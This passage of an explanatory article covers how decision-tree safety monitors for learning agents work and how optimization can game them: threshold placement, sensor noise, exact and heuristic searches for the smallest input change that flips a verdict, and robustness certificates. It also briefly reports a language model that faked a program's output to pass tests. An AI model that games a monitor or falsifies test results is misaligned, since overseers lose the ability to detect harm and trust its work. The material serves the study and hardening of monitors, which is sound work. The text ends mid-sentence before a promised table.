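# Can an optimizing agent learn to game a tree-based safety monitor?

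## What a tree-based safety monitor is and how an agent meets one

A safety monitor is a component that reads the states or actions of an automated agent and allows, flags, penalizes or blocks them. The agent might be a warehouse robot, a driving program, or a language model with permission to send email and move money. A tree-based monitor uses one or more decision trees, which are models that sort an input through yes-or-no comparisons to reach a verdict. The comparisons are fixed and simple ("speed above 10"), while the harm the monitor exists to prevent usually is not. This gap matters more when the agent learns, as many do, because training adjusts its behaviour to raise a score. If passing the comparisons helps the score, training may produce behaviour that passes them and still does the harm.

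### From one tree to many

A delivery robot's monitor might read two features, the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres and the robot's speed in metres per second. The tree first checks whether the distance is below 5. If it is, the monitor flags the robot when its speed is above 1. Otherwise, the monitor flags it only when its speed is above 4. Each comparison is a split, the number in it is a threshold, and each end point, which holds a verdict, is a leaf. This tree has three splits and four leaves.

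The monitor therefore flags a robot moving at 2 metres per second at 4.99 metres and passes it at 5, although the danger hardly changes over that centimetre. A robot doing 4 metres per second at exactly 5 metres gets the same verdict as one parked 30 metres from anything, because both fall in the same leaf. On a chart of distance against speed, every leaf is a rectangle. With more features, each leaf is a box in more dimensions, and the verdict is the same everywhere inside it.

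An engineer can write such a tree by hand, but more often a learning algorithm builds it from examples that people or simulators have labelled safe or unsafe. The algorithm tries many splits, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats this on each side until nearly all the examples in each group share a label or the tree reaches a size limit. The thresholds depend on which examples are in the data. If the furthest collision was at 4.8 metres and the closest safe pass was at 5.2, any threshold between those distances fits the data equally well.

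A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and considers only a random subset of the features at each split, so that the trees differ, and then averages their outputs. Suppose three trees put the distance threshold at 4.5, 5 and 5.5 metres. For a robot at 4.8 metres moving at 2 metres per second, two of the three trees give a flag, so the average is 67%, and a monitor that acts at 50% raises the flag. As the distance changes, the average moves in several small steps instead of one jump, but the 50% rule turns those steps back into a single abrupt switch between flag and no flag.

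Gradient boosting adds the outputs of its trees, whereas a forest averages them. The algorithm grows the trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects errors that remain in the sum of the earlier ones. Suppose a monitor raises a flag whenever the total is positive. One tree might contribute +1.2 below 5 metres and −0.8 beyond, and the next +1.0 above 3 metres per second and −0.4 below. At 6 metres and 3.5 metres per second, the total is +0.2, so the monitor raises a flag. Slowing to 2.5 metres per second lowers the total to −1.2, which clears the flag. Like a single tree, either kind of ensemble divides the feature space into boxes with one output each, but it creates far more boxes.

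Trees suit monitoring partly for practical reasons. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, ruled out deep neural networks because they wanted a monitor that could run on a drone or small robot with little computing power to spare. They chose a random forest, which runs in a few milliseconds and was more accurate than the single decision trees and nearest-neighbour method they also tried. A single tree is easier to interpret, because a person can follow one path from top to leaf and see exactly why the monitor flagged the robot. This is harder with a forest of several hundred trees. Each leaf of a tree is a short list of inequalities, so a program can also prove a claim such as "no robot within 2 metres of an obstacle passes at more than 1 metre per second" by checking every leaf. This takes four checks for the robot's tree and many more for an ensemble.

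### Where training meets the monitor

Many agents of this kind learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, then receives a numerical reward as the environment moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to make the total reward as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. In some methods the agent learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state. These estimates are called Q-values, and the trained agent picks the action with the highest one. In a highway simulation that Zolfagharian and colleagues used, the reward depends only on speed, lane and collisions. The car gets 0.4 for driving fast and 0.1 for keeping to the rightmost lane, and it loses 10 for a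 collision.

A monitor can enter this process at four points. The most direct is the training reward, where each flag subtracts a penalty from the score. Training then rewards the agent for avoiding flags as well as for doing its task, and avoiding a penalty helps its score exactly as much as earning the same number of points on the task.

A filter discards flagged episodes before the policy learns from them, so the policy receives no penalty for being flagged. The filter still selects for behaviour that passes the monitor, including any harmful behaviour the monitor missed, because the policy learns only from those episodes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared penalties with filters for language models, using monitors that were not trees. It found that a stronger training signal from the monitor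 suppresses bad behaviour more but also puts the monitor under more optimization pressure.

The monitor can also block actions while the agent trains, and is then called a shield. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a module between the policy and the environment that masks forbidden actions when the agent chooses from a short list, or adjusts the action when the control is continuous, like a steering angle. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded agents crossing a grid with lava tiles earned high reward early and committed few violations, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

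A shield comes under optimization pressure even when blocked actions carry no penalty, though the pressure is less obvious in that case. The agent can earn reward only through actions the shield permits, so if the shield permits a dangerous action that earns high reward, training will favour that action. Some designs also penalize the agent. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes one in which a human overseer cancels dangerous actions and the agent loses reward for them, so that over time it learns to avoid whatever the overseer would have cancelled.

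Only an alarm that engineers attach after training does not affect the policy, and only while the policy stays frozen. If the engineers retrain the agent on the alarms it triggers, or test ten agents and deploy the one that triggered the fewest, they are also optimizing against the monitor, just more slowly.

### SMARLA, an alarm for trained agents

SMARLA, built by Zolfagharian and colleagues, is an alarm of this last kind. Its inputs are Q-values, the agent's forecasts of reward, rather than speeds and distances. It relies on the assumption that patterns in these values that preceded violations in the past will precede them again.

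The designers first reduce the number of states. They choose a bucket width d, then divide each Q-value by d and round up to get its bucket number. Two states count as the same "abstract state" if, for every available action, their Q-values fall in the same bucket. The highway task uses d = 0.2, so Q-values of 0.31 and 0.39 both go into bucket 2 and 0.41 goes into bucket 3. Grouping states this way reduced 115,730 highway states to 136 abstract ones. In Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, it reduced 424,962 states to 1,659.

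An episode then becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each abstract state the agent has visited so far. The row doesn't record the order or number of visits. For training data, the designers ran each finished agent from varied starting points, for 2,200 episodes in two of the tasks and 4,000 on the highway. They labelled the episodes that contained a violation and fitted a random forest to the rows. Each split in the forest checks whether the agent has visited a particular abstract state. The numerical thresholds come one stage earlier, at the edges of the buckets.

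SMARLA extends the row at every time step, and the forest returns a probability, averaged across its trees, that the episode will end in a violation. SMARLA also computes a 95% confidence interval around this average from the spread of the individual trees' outputs, and raises an alarm once the upper end of the interval passes 50%. This rule is deliberately cautious, since disagreement among the trees widens the interval and triggers the alarm earlier.

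Across 1,000 test episodes per task, SMARLA caught all 99 violations in Cart-Pole and all 132 in Mountain-Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley without crossing the left border. On the highway it caught 40 of 59 collisions. It raised false alarms in about 1%, 0.2% and 4.8% of the safe episodes, respectively. Its warnings came early, with an average of 71% of the steps remaining in Cart-Pole, 77% in Mountain-Car and 45% on the highway.

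These figures are good, but the agents had finished learning before their monitors were built, and every test episode continued after the alarm, so SMARLA never influenced an agent's behavior. Ray (2026) argues more generally in *What Can Be Enforced?* that when a gate blocks an agent's actions and this changes what the agent does next, scores collected without the gate may not describe how the agent behaves with it.

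Another difficulty with using SMARLA during the agent's training is that a penalty for setting off the alarm would change the monitor's inputs. Those inputs depend on Q-values, which are forecasts of reward. SMARLA also ignores abstract states that never appeared in the forest's training data. This worked because few turned up, but a policy that kept changing would presumably produce more.

### A shield that trees explain

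Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give trees quite a different job. They start from a world model, which lists the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and from a formal statement of what must not happen, such as a collision. From these a program computes the risk of each state, meaning the probability of a violation within the next h steps if the agent always takes the safest action open to it. The risk of taking action a in state s is the average risk of the states s′ that may follow, weighted by their probabilities P:

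risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

The shield blocks an action when its risk exceeds a limit that the user sets. In one of the test tasks, a slippery grid with holes, the limit was 0.075. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a state of risk 0.02 and a 10% chance of leading to a state of risk 0.5, its risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, and the shield permits it. If the worse state had a risk of 0.6, the action's risk would be 0.078 and the shield would block it.

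This calculation sorts the states into four classes. In a safe state, every action is within the limit, and in a critical state, only some are. In a dangerous state, no action is within the limit, though no violation has happened yet, and the shield permits only the least risky action. In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened.

The shield is now complete, but it is a lookup table that no one can read, and the trees explain it. In an example from Rieder and colleagues, a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the operator wants to know why the vehicle may not keep its speed. A first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A second tree covers the actions in that leaf and shows that below 5 metres only braking is safe. If the operator wants more detail, a third diagram shows that keeping the speed takes the vehicle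 to position 5, where even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

The trees are much smaller than the table. For a two-lane highway on which the car can change its speed, the table had 3,553 entries, while a single tree for the whole shield had 113 nodes. In the hierarchy, the first tree had 9 nodes and the second-level trees averaged 33. With three lanes, the table grew to 232,216 entries and the first tree in the hierarchy to 57 nodes.

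The first tree has to classify every state in the world model without error, so an agent cannot profit in any of those states from a mismatch between the tree and the computed risk classes. Any weakness is in the world model or in the statement of what must not happen. Rieder and colleagues trained agents under their shields. On the slippery grid, the shielded agents learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded ones stayed in the safe area near the start. On the three-lane highway, a few crashes occurred despite the shield, and the researchers attributed them to an inexact world model.

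### Written rules for language-model agents

Developers now place similar comparisons around language-model agents, mostly by hand. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, a rule can hold a money transfer to someone outside the family until the user confirms it. One available condition is whether an obstacle is within a distance n, which works like a split in a tree. A sample rule in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* lets a customer-service agent issue refunds only below $200, and the operator can choose whether the rules block a request or only log the result. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checks rules that deny a tool before rules that require a person's approval. Such checks are fast and predictable. *NOMOS* (2026) describes gates that decide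 in microseconds without calling a language model, but it also notes that a layer with no judgment executes a defective rule exactly as written.

### Gaming, error and deception

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define their subject as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without bringing about the outcome its designers intended. Their everyday example is a student who copies someone else's homework to get the marks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. An agent games a monitor when optimization leads it to satisfy the monitor's rules while doing worse on their intent. That intent is to prevent some harm, and someone has to measure the harm independently of the monitor, because the monitor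 will still approve the agent's behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot used to keep 8 metres from the shelves, and training has led it to drive past them at a distance of 5.1 metres and a speed of 4 metres per second. The tree approves every trip. If the accident log shows more collisions with people stepping out from behind the shelves, the robot is gaming the tree.

Ordinary error is different from gaming and far more common. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule system for agents, warns that a wrong rule or a missing exception can still produce an incorrect decision. This can happen whether or not anything has been optimized against the rules. The 19 highway collisions that SMARLA missed are ordinary errors, because nothing had pushed the car toward situations the monitor misjudges. The crashes under Rieder and colleagues' shield are harder to classify, because the agent was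 learning at the time and the crashes alone don't show whether training made them more likely.

An agent can also game a monitor without intending to deceive it. The robot's policy may be only a small function from sensor readings to wheel speeds, with no representation of the tree, and training can still bring the robot to 5.1 metres if the score is highest there. In other cases the deception is deliberate. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini, unable to compile a database program, read the test file and made a fake version that imitated the expected output, after writing in its reasoning that this would satisfy the checks.

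## How small changes in the input flip a tree's verdict

### Where training puts a threshold

Any threshold between 4.8 and 5.2 metres would have fitted the delivery robot's training data equally well. Tree-learning software often breaks such a tie by taking the midpoint of the two neighbouring values, so the robot's threshold is exactly 5 metres.

Tree-learning algorithms usually choose splits by a score, such as information gain, that measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about the label but ignores how far the data lie from the threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the consequence with ten points and two features. Standard training picks a split on one feature that classifies eight points correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that small changes could put every one of them on the wrong side.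 A split on the other feature classifies only seven correctly, but all seven stay correct under any change of the same size.

Midpoints can also land in the wrong place when one label is rare, as violations usually are. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025), in *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*, worked through a simple case with one feature that runs from 0 to 1 and a label that depends only on whether the feature exceeds a true boundary t. If k of the n training examples lie above the boundary, and the examples on each side spread evenly, the learned threshold is on average

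½ × [ t(n − k)/(n − k + 1) + t + (1 − t)/(k + 1) ]

Suppose harm begins at t = 0.5 and 5 of 100 examples are harmful. The highest of the 95 safe examples averages 0.495, close to the boundary, but the harmful ones are sparser, so the lowest of them averages 0.583. The tree splits at the midpoint, which averages 0.539, and so passes harmful states between 0.5 and 0.539, about 8% of the harmful range. This error favours the common label, but Phelps and colleagues found the opposite bias when the true boundary was close enough to the top of the range, and also in some trees grown on features unrelated to the label.

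### Sensor noise near a split

Suppose a robot's distance sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The tree should flag a robot at 4.9 metres moving at 2 metres per second. That distance is one standard deviation below the 5-metre split, so about 16% of readings come out above 5 metres and the tree wrongly passes the robot. At 4.8 metres, two standard deviations below the split, this happens about 2% of the time, and at 4.7 metres about 0.1%.

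Those rates apply to a single reading. If the monitor takes ten readings with independent errors, and the robot may proceed as soon as one reading passes, the chance of a wrongful pass rises to 82% at 4.9 metres and 21% at 4.8 metres.

Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, give an exact calculation for trees with any number of features. It divides the feature space into boxes and adds up the probability that a noisy reading falls in a box with the original verdict:

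R(x) = Σ P(x + noise falls in box B), over all boxes B with the same verdict as x

The tree still flags a robot at 4.9 metres and 1.2 metres per second if the distance reads below 5 and the speed reads above 1. If the speed reading also has a standard deviation of 0.1, these conditions have probabilities of 0.841 and 0.977, so the tree flags the robot with a probability of 0.82. The other flagging leaf, for speeds above 4, adds practically nothing to this.

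Schweimer and Scher applied the method to a small tree that identifies species of iris from four measurements. For six of the 15 test flowers, the verdict had a probability above 0.99 of staying the same under noise, but for two the probability was below 0.6. The researchers chose the noise level for illustration, so we can conclude little about real irises from these figures, but the spread shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to the reliability of any single verdict.

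For an ensemble, the calculation has to merge the thresholds of all the trees into one grid of boxes. Averaging the trees' probabilities would give a wrong answer, because two trees may fail on the same readings or on different ones. The grid grows so quickly that, with a forest of only five shallow trees reading 25 pixels, the calculation took up to 15 minutes for one image. Counting only the boxes near the image cut the longest time to 99 seconds and barely changed the result.

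### Why the gradient is no help

Noise pushes a reading in a random direction, whereas someone trying to flip a verdict would look for the best direction. For a neural network, the usual guide is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. A search can follow the gradient downhill in small steps until the verdict flips.

A tree offers no such guide. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second, the output is "flag" at 4.5 metres and still "flag" at 4.51, so the slope is zero. It stays zero up to 5 metres, where the output jumps and no slope exists. An ensemble's output changes in smaller steps, but each step is also flat.

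Some designers treat this flatness as protection. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a design for detecting intrusions into computer networks, adds two kinds of gradient-boosted ensemble, XGBoost and LightGBM, to an existing pool of classifiers, partly on the grounds that gradient directions computed against tree ensembles are "largely uninformative". That claim is correct, and the flatness does stop a search that relies on gradients. But the robot at 4.99 metres is still one centimetre from a different verdict.

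Chen and colleagues report experiments that contradict the belief that trees are safer than neural networks because a tree's output is not smooth. They also describe a similar episode with neural networks, in which a later attack got around several proposed defences that worked by obscuring the gradient.

Flatness matters even less if the optimizer never computes the monitor's gradient. Reinforcement learning needs only the rewards, and the robot can learn from a reward that drops abruptly at 5 metres once it has been on both sides. Sensor noise also smooths the step. With the sensor above, the monitor flags 98% of readings at 4.8 metres, 84% at 4.9 and 50% at 5, so the robot's average penalty falls gradually as it approaches the threshold.

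### The nearest leaf with another verdict

The alternative to following a slope is to use the tree's own structure. The goal is the robustness radius, the size of the smallest change δ that flips the verdict f on an input x:

r*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The bars stand for a measure of size, and researchers use several. L∞ takes the largest change to any one feature, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is straight-line distance, and L0 counts how many features changed. Features in different units need a common scale first, usually 0 to 1 or standard deviations. In SMARLA's forest, each input is a 1 or a 0 for whether the agent visited an abstract state, so any change has an L∞ size of 1. The useful measure there is L0, the number of states the agent would have to visit or avoid to flip the verdict.

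For a single tree, the radius is easy to compute. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. It finds the box of inputs that each leaf covers. For every leaf with a different verdict, it measures how far each feature would have to move to enter the box, and takes the largest of these gaps as the leaf's distance. The smallest of these distances is the radius.

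Suppose the monitor flags a robot that is 4.7 metres from an obstacle and moving at 2.2 metres per second, and that a change of one metre counts the same as a change of one metre per second. The robot would pass if it slowed by 1.2 metres per second, which would put it in the leaf for slow robots close to an obstacle. It would also pass if it were 0.3 metres further away, because it would then be in the leaf for robots beyond 5 metres, and its speed is already below that leaf's limit of 4 metres per second. The radius is the smaller of these two changes, 0.3.

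An older search method by Papernot and colleagues starts at the input's leaf and looks through the tree for a nearby leaf with a different verdict, but it isn't guaranteed to find the closest one. Chen and colleagues compared it with an exact search on ordinary, unhardened trees. On a set of diabetes records, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1, the older method flipped verdicts with an average L∞ change of 0.206, while the true minimum averaged 0.060. The older method therefore made the tree look more than three times as robust as it was.

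A small radius is not always a defect, because any useful monitor has to change its verdict somewhere. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) defines a model as robust against noise if no change within a given margin alters its output, whatever the input. Taken literally, no tree with two different outputs can meet this standard, because some inputs always lie right beside a split. Near a real boundary between safe and unsafe, a small change should flip the verdict. A flip is a mistake only when the danger has stayed the same, as when the robot moves from 4.99 metres to 5.

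### Exact search in an ensemble

In an ensemble, moving the input to the nearest leaf that changes one tree's output may not flip the verdict. In the earlier forest of three trees that split the distance at 4.5, 5 and 5.5 metres, a robot at 4.4 metres and 2 metres per second gets three flags. At 4.5 metres the first tree changes its output, but the other two still flag the robot and form a majority. The verdict flips only at 5 metres, after a change of 0.6 metres.

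This is easy to see with three trees, but K trees with N leaves each have N^K combinations of leaves. Many of these are impossible, since a distance can't be both below 4.5 and above 5, but a large ensemble still has far too many possible combinations to list.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all m clauses in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs −m if the clause fails and +1 otherwise. The total is +m if every clause holds and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause fails, so finding an input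 with a positive total solves the puzzle.

This result concerns the hardest possible ensembles, and trained ones are often easier. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for trained ensembles as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a solver minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Commercial solvers handle many such problems well.

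The program has a variable p for each distinct split, equal to 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. In the three-tree forest, p₁, p₂ and p₃ record whether the distance is below 4.5, 5 and 5.5 metres. Anything below 4.5 is also below 5 and 5.5, so the program adds a consistency constraint:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃

Each leaf also has a variable, equal to 1 if the input lands there. The leaf variables in a tree must add up to 1, and further constraints tie them to the splits, so that a leaf's variable can be 1 only if every comparison on the path to it has the result that path requires. With the speed fixed at 2 metres per second, the input can reach only two leaves in each tree in the example, and the variable for the tree's flagging leaf, a, equals the p of its distance split.

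Another constraint requires the verdict to change. For a boosted ensemble, the leaf values must add up to the other side of zero. For this forest, at most one of the three trees may still raise a flag:

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1

The remaining part is the objective, the size of the change. Only the interval between neighbouring thresholds matters, because the verdict is the same throughout it, and the cheapest way to enter an interval is to stop at its near edge. From 4.4 metres, this costs 0.1 for the interval that starts at 4.5, 0.6 for the one that starts at 5, and 1.1 for the one that starts at 5.5. A weighted sum of the split variables reproduces all these costs:

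cost = 1.1 − 0.1p₁ − 0.5p₂ − 0.5p₃

The verdict constraint rules out the unchanged robot, which has all three p's equal to 1 and an objective value of 0. It also rules out the interval from 4.5 to 5. Of the remaining choices, p₁ = 0, p₂ = 0 and p₃ = 1 has the lowest objective value, 0.6. The program for a real ensemble has the same parts but thousands of variables.

Kantchelian and colleagues used the program to compare seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. These included a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees, which misclassified only 0.25% of test images, and a forest of 80 trees, which misclassified only 0.20%. On 100 images that every model classified correctly, smaller changes were enough to flip the two tree ensembles' verdicts than the other models', under all four measures of size. Chen and colleagues later trained a similar boosted model and found an average radius of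 0.064 under L∞, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Changing each pixel by at most 6.4% of the scale could make the model classify a typical 2 as a 6, while a person would still see a 2.

The ranking is slightly biased against the trees. The program finds the true smallest change for tree ensembles and linear models. For the neural network and one other model, the researchers had to use searches that may miss it, so those models may be more fragile than they appeared.

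### A faster search through neighbouring leaves

Exact search becomes slow as ensembles grow. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) found that it took an average of 52 minutes per input for a boosted model of 300 trees trained on particle-physics data. For some models, the solver does not finish in a practical amount of time.

Their alternative is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. It describes an input by its combination of leaves, one per tree, and starts from an input that has the other verdict. It then looks at the combinations that differ in a single tree, discards any that are impossible or give the original verdict, and moves to the remaining one closest to the original input. It repeats this until none of them is closer. To save time, it considers only the trees whose boxes stop the input from moving closer, because changing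 a leaf in any other tree cannot help.

In the three-tree forest, the search might start with a robot at 7 metres, which all three trees pass. The closest point with that combination of leaves is 5.5 metres. Letting the third tree flag the robot reduces the distance to 5 metres, and the forest still passes the robot by two votes to one. If the second tree flagged it too, the verdict would change back to a flag, so the search stops at 5 metres, which is also the exact program's answer.

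A search that takes small steps through the feature space may cross a large flat region without changing the output. Moving from one combination of leaves to the next avoids this problem because each step changes a leaf. This method can still get stuck at a combination that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by starting from 20 random points and keeping the best result.

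On a model that recognizes all ten handwritten digits, with 200 trees for each digit, the exact program took 375 seconds per image and the leaf search took 0.237 seconds. The leaf search's average change was 2.07 times the minimum needed to flip the verdict. Two general-purpose methods that use only the model's verdicts needed changes 8 and 14 times the minimum, and took longer than the leaf search. On the particle-physics model, the leaf search took 0.036 seconds and its average change matched the minimum to the precision reported. For random forests, its average L2 change was within 7% of the minimum on all nine data sets.

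In the exact results under L∞, the average minimum change needed to flip the verdict was larger for the forest than for the boosted model on seven of the nine data sets. This suggests that averaging helps somewhat, but the comparison is rough because the models differed in size and accuracy and the researchers did not always use the same number of test inputs.

Researchers still use both methods to evaluate tree models. Chen and colleagues used the exact program to check whether a new way of training had made their trees more robust, and Zhang and colleagues proposed the leaf search as a benchmark for such work. For a safety monitor, either method can measure how small a change in the input would remove a flag. Any flip that a search finds proves that the radius is no larger than that change. Ruling out every flip within a given distance requires a proof, because a better search might succeed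 where another failed.

### One model with two very different scores

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how much a model's apparent robustness depends on the search used to attack it. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on four security datasets. One contained 10,000 web addresses, half of them phishing sites, each described by 48 features. On this dataset, both models had 200 trees and correctly classified about 98% of unaltered test addresses.

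The researchers then used three search methods to alter the features of 300 test examples, or 120 for the slowest method, by up to 0.30 standard deviations each. Their robustness index is the model's accuracy averaged over ten limits on these changes, from 0 to 0.30. If no search could make a model misclassify more examples, its index would equal its ordinary accuracy.

One of the methods, ZOO, estimates the gradient by nudging each feature slightly and recording how much the model's error changes. It then moves every feature in the direction that seemed to increase the error. Against XGBoost, most nudges leave the input in the same leaves and don't change the error, so ZOO moves more or less at random. Square Attack tries random changes without estimating the gradient and keeps those that increase the error. HopSkipJump, the slowest, uses only the model's verdicts and searches along the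 boundary between them.

| Data | Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Index under ZOO | Index under Square Attack | Index under HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing addresses | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| Network intrusions (UNSW-NB15) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| Network intrusions (UNSW-NB15) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
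| Connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| Connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost had an index of 0.98 under ZOO, which makes it look almost impossible to fool, but only 0.36 under Square Attack. ZOO did worse even though it could query the model 980 times per address at each limit, compared with 150 for Square Attack. In a separate test, letting ZOO take 200 steps instead of 20 did not improve its result against XGBoost.

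The figures in the table come from single runs with fixed random seeds. Rajhans and Khawarev also repeated the comparison with five seeds, which changed the training data, the models and the test examples. The gap between the two indices for XGBoost on phishing data averaged 0.575, with a standard deviation of 0.029, so the exact values are uncertain but the gap is not due to chance. The average gap was also above 0.5 for the other three data sets.

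The random forest did better on the phishing data, with an index of 0.915 under ZOO and 0.793 under Square Attack. Averaging gives a forest more and smaller steps, so ZOO's nudges cross a threshold more often and fewer of its gradient estimates are zero. But on the UNSW-NB15 intrusion data, the forest's index under Square Attack was 0.184, the lowest in the study, and its accuracy fell almost to zero once the limit on input changes passed 0.167 standard deviations. The same forest's index under HopSkipJump was 0.844. A search that avoids ZOO's problem can therefore still miss a severe weakness, so a high index under one method is weak evidence of robustness.

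The low scores also need some caution, because the searches altered each feature independently. Many phishing features are yes-or-no facts about an address, and a change of 0.3 standard deviations gives them values that no real address has. In network traffic, the number of packets limits the number of bytes, so some altered records could not exist. A real attacker might therefore find the models harder to fool than the index suggests, although a search with more than 150 queries might find more flips.

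A monitored agent faces similar limits. Unless it can tamper with the sensors, the robot can lower its speed reading only by slowing down, which changes its distance to the next obstacle a moment later. Kantchelian and colleagues note that their program can include dependencies between features as extra constraints, so an exact search can exclude at least some of the flips the robot could never cause.

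## Proving that a verdict cannot be flipped, and what the proof covers

A certificate proves that no change up to a certain size flips the verdict, which puts a lower limit on the robustness radius, while a search that finds a flip puts an upper limit on it. For a single tree, a program can find the exact radius almost instantly. Ensembles take more computation, and much of the research has gone into reducing it. The proof covers only whether the verdict changes, so it can hold for a wrong verdict as well as a right one.

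### The exact radius for one tree

If the engineers had trained the delivery robot's monitor only on slow robots, the tree would not have learned the split at 4 metres per second and would have had three leaves instead of four.

Chen and colleagues build the leaves' boxes from the top of the tree down. The starting box covers every possible input, so each feature's interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Each split then cuts one interval in two and leaves the others unchanged. For the three-leaf tree, this gives:

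| Leaf | Distance (metres) | Speed (metres per second) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 or more | any | pass |
| B | below 5 | 1 or less | pass |
| C | below 5 | above 1 | flag |

If a leaf's interval for one feature runs from l to r, an input with the value x has this gap to close:

gap = 0 if x lies between l and r; x − r if x is above r; l − x if x is below l

As before, a leaf's distance under L∞ is the largest gap, and the radius is the smallest distance to a leaf with a different verdict.

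A robot at 5.5 metres moving at 0.4 metres per second passes, and only leaf C would change that verdict. To enter leaf C, the robot has to change both its distance by 0.5 metres and its speed by 0.6 metres per second. If one metre again counts the same as one metre per second, the radius is 0.6 under L∞, 0.78 under L2 and 1.1 under L1. The L∞ certificate guarantees that the robot passes as long as neither reading changes by more than 0.6.

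If the program stored a full box for every leaf, its running time would also grow with the number of features. Chen and colleagues avoid this by keeping a single box as the program walks through the tree and updating one interval at each split.

### Overlapping boxes in an ensemble

For an ensemble, the program has to consider combinations of leaves, which makes the general problem NP-complete. Chen and colleagues found a useful shortcut by restating the problem in terms of which boxes overlap.

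Their method first fixes a limit ε on how much the input can change and discards every leaf whose box the input cannot reach within that limit. It then draws a graph with a point for each remaining leaf and a line between any two leaves from different trees whose boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points in which every pair is joined by a line. Any input within the limit lands in one leaf of each tree, and those leaves form a clique.

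The reverse is also true for boxes. If every two boxes in a group overlap, the whole group shares a point. If every two intervals on a line overlap, the highest of the left ends is below the lowest of the right ends, and everything between those two ends belongs to all the intervals. A box is one interval per feature, so the argument applies to each feature in turn. (Discs don't have this property, since three discs can overlap in pairs without sharing a point.) The verdict can flip within ε only if some clique with one leaf per tree has values that add up to the other verdict.

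For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the exact check takes time on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. For 100 trees of eight leaves and the robot's two features, the first figure has 91 digits, but the second is only about 2.6 million. The check is useless for a monitor like SMARLA, whose highway version can read 136 features, because the number of features is the exponent in the second figure.

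For larger problems, Chen and colleagues compute a bound instead. The simplest version adds up the values of the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree, without checking whether one input could reach all of those leaves. If this total leaves the verdict unchanged, the verdict is certified. Otherwise, the program merges the trees in small groups, keeps only the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap, and recomputes the bound.

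Suppose three trees vote by majority on whether to flag a robot moving at 2 metres per second. The first flags speeds above 1.8. The second, trained on accidents with slow, heavily loaded robots, flags speeds of 2.2 or less. The third flags speeds above 1, so all three flag this robot. If the speed reading can change by up to 0.3, the first tree could stop flagging the robot at 1.7, and the second could stop at 2.3. The simple bound subtracts both votes, which leaves only one of three, so it can't certify the flag. Merging the first two trees shows that they can't both stop flagging the robot, because the speed would have to be at most 1.8 and also above 2.2. At most one vote can change, so the flag is certified.

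The program can stop after any round of merging and still have a valid bound. If it merges everything, the answer is exact, but that can take exponential time. Chen and colleagues compared their bound with the exact integer program on boosted models for nine data sets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. These are four of the results:

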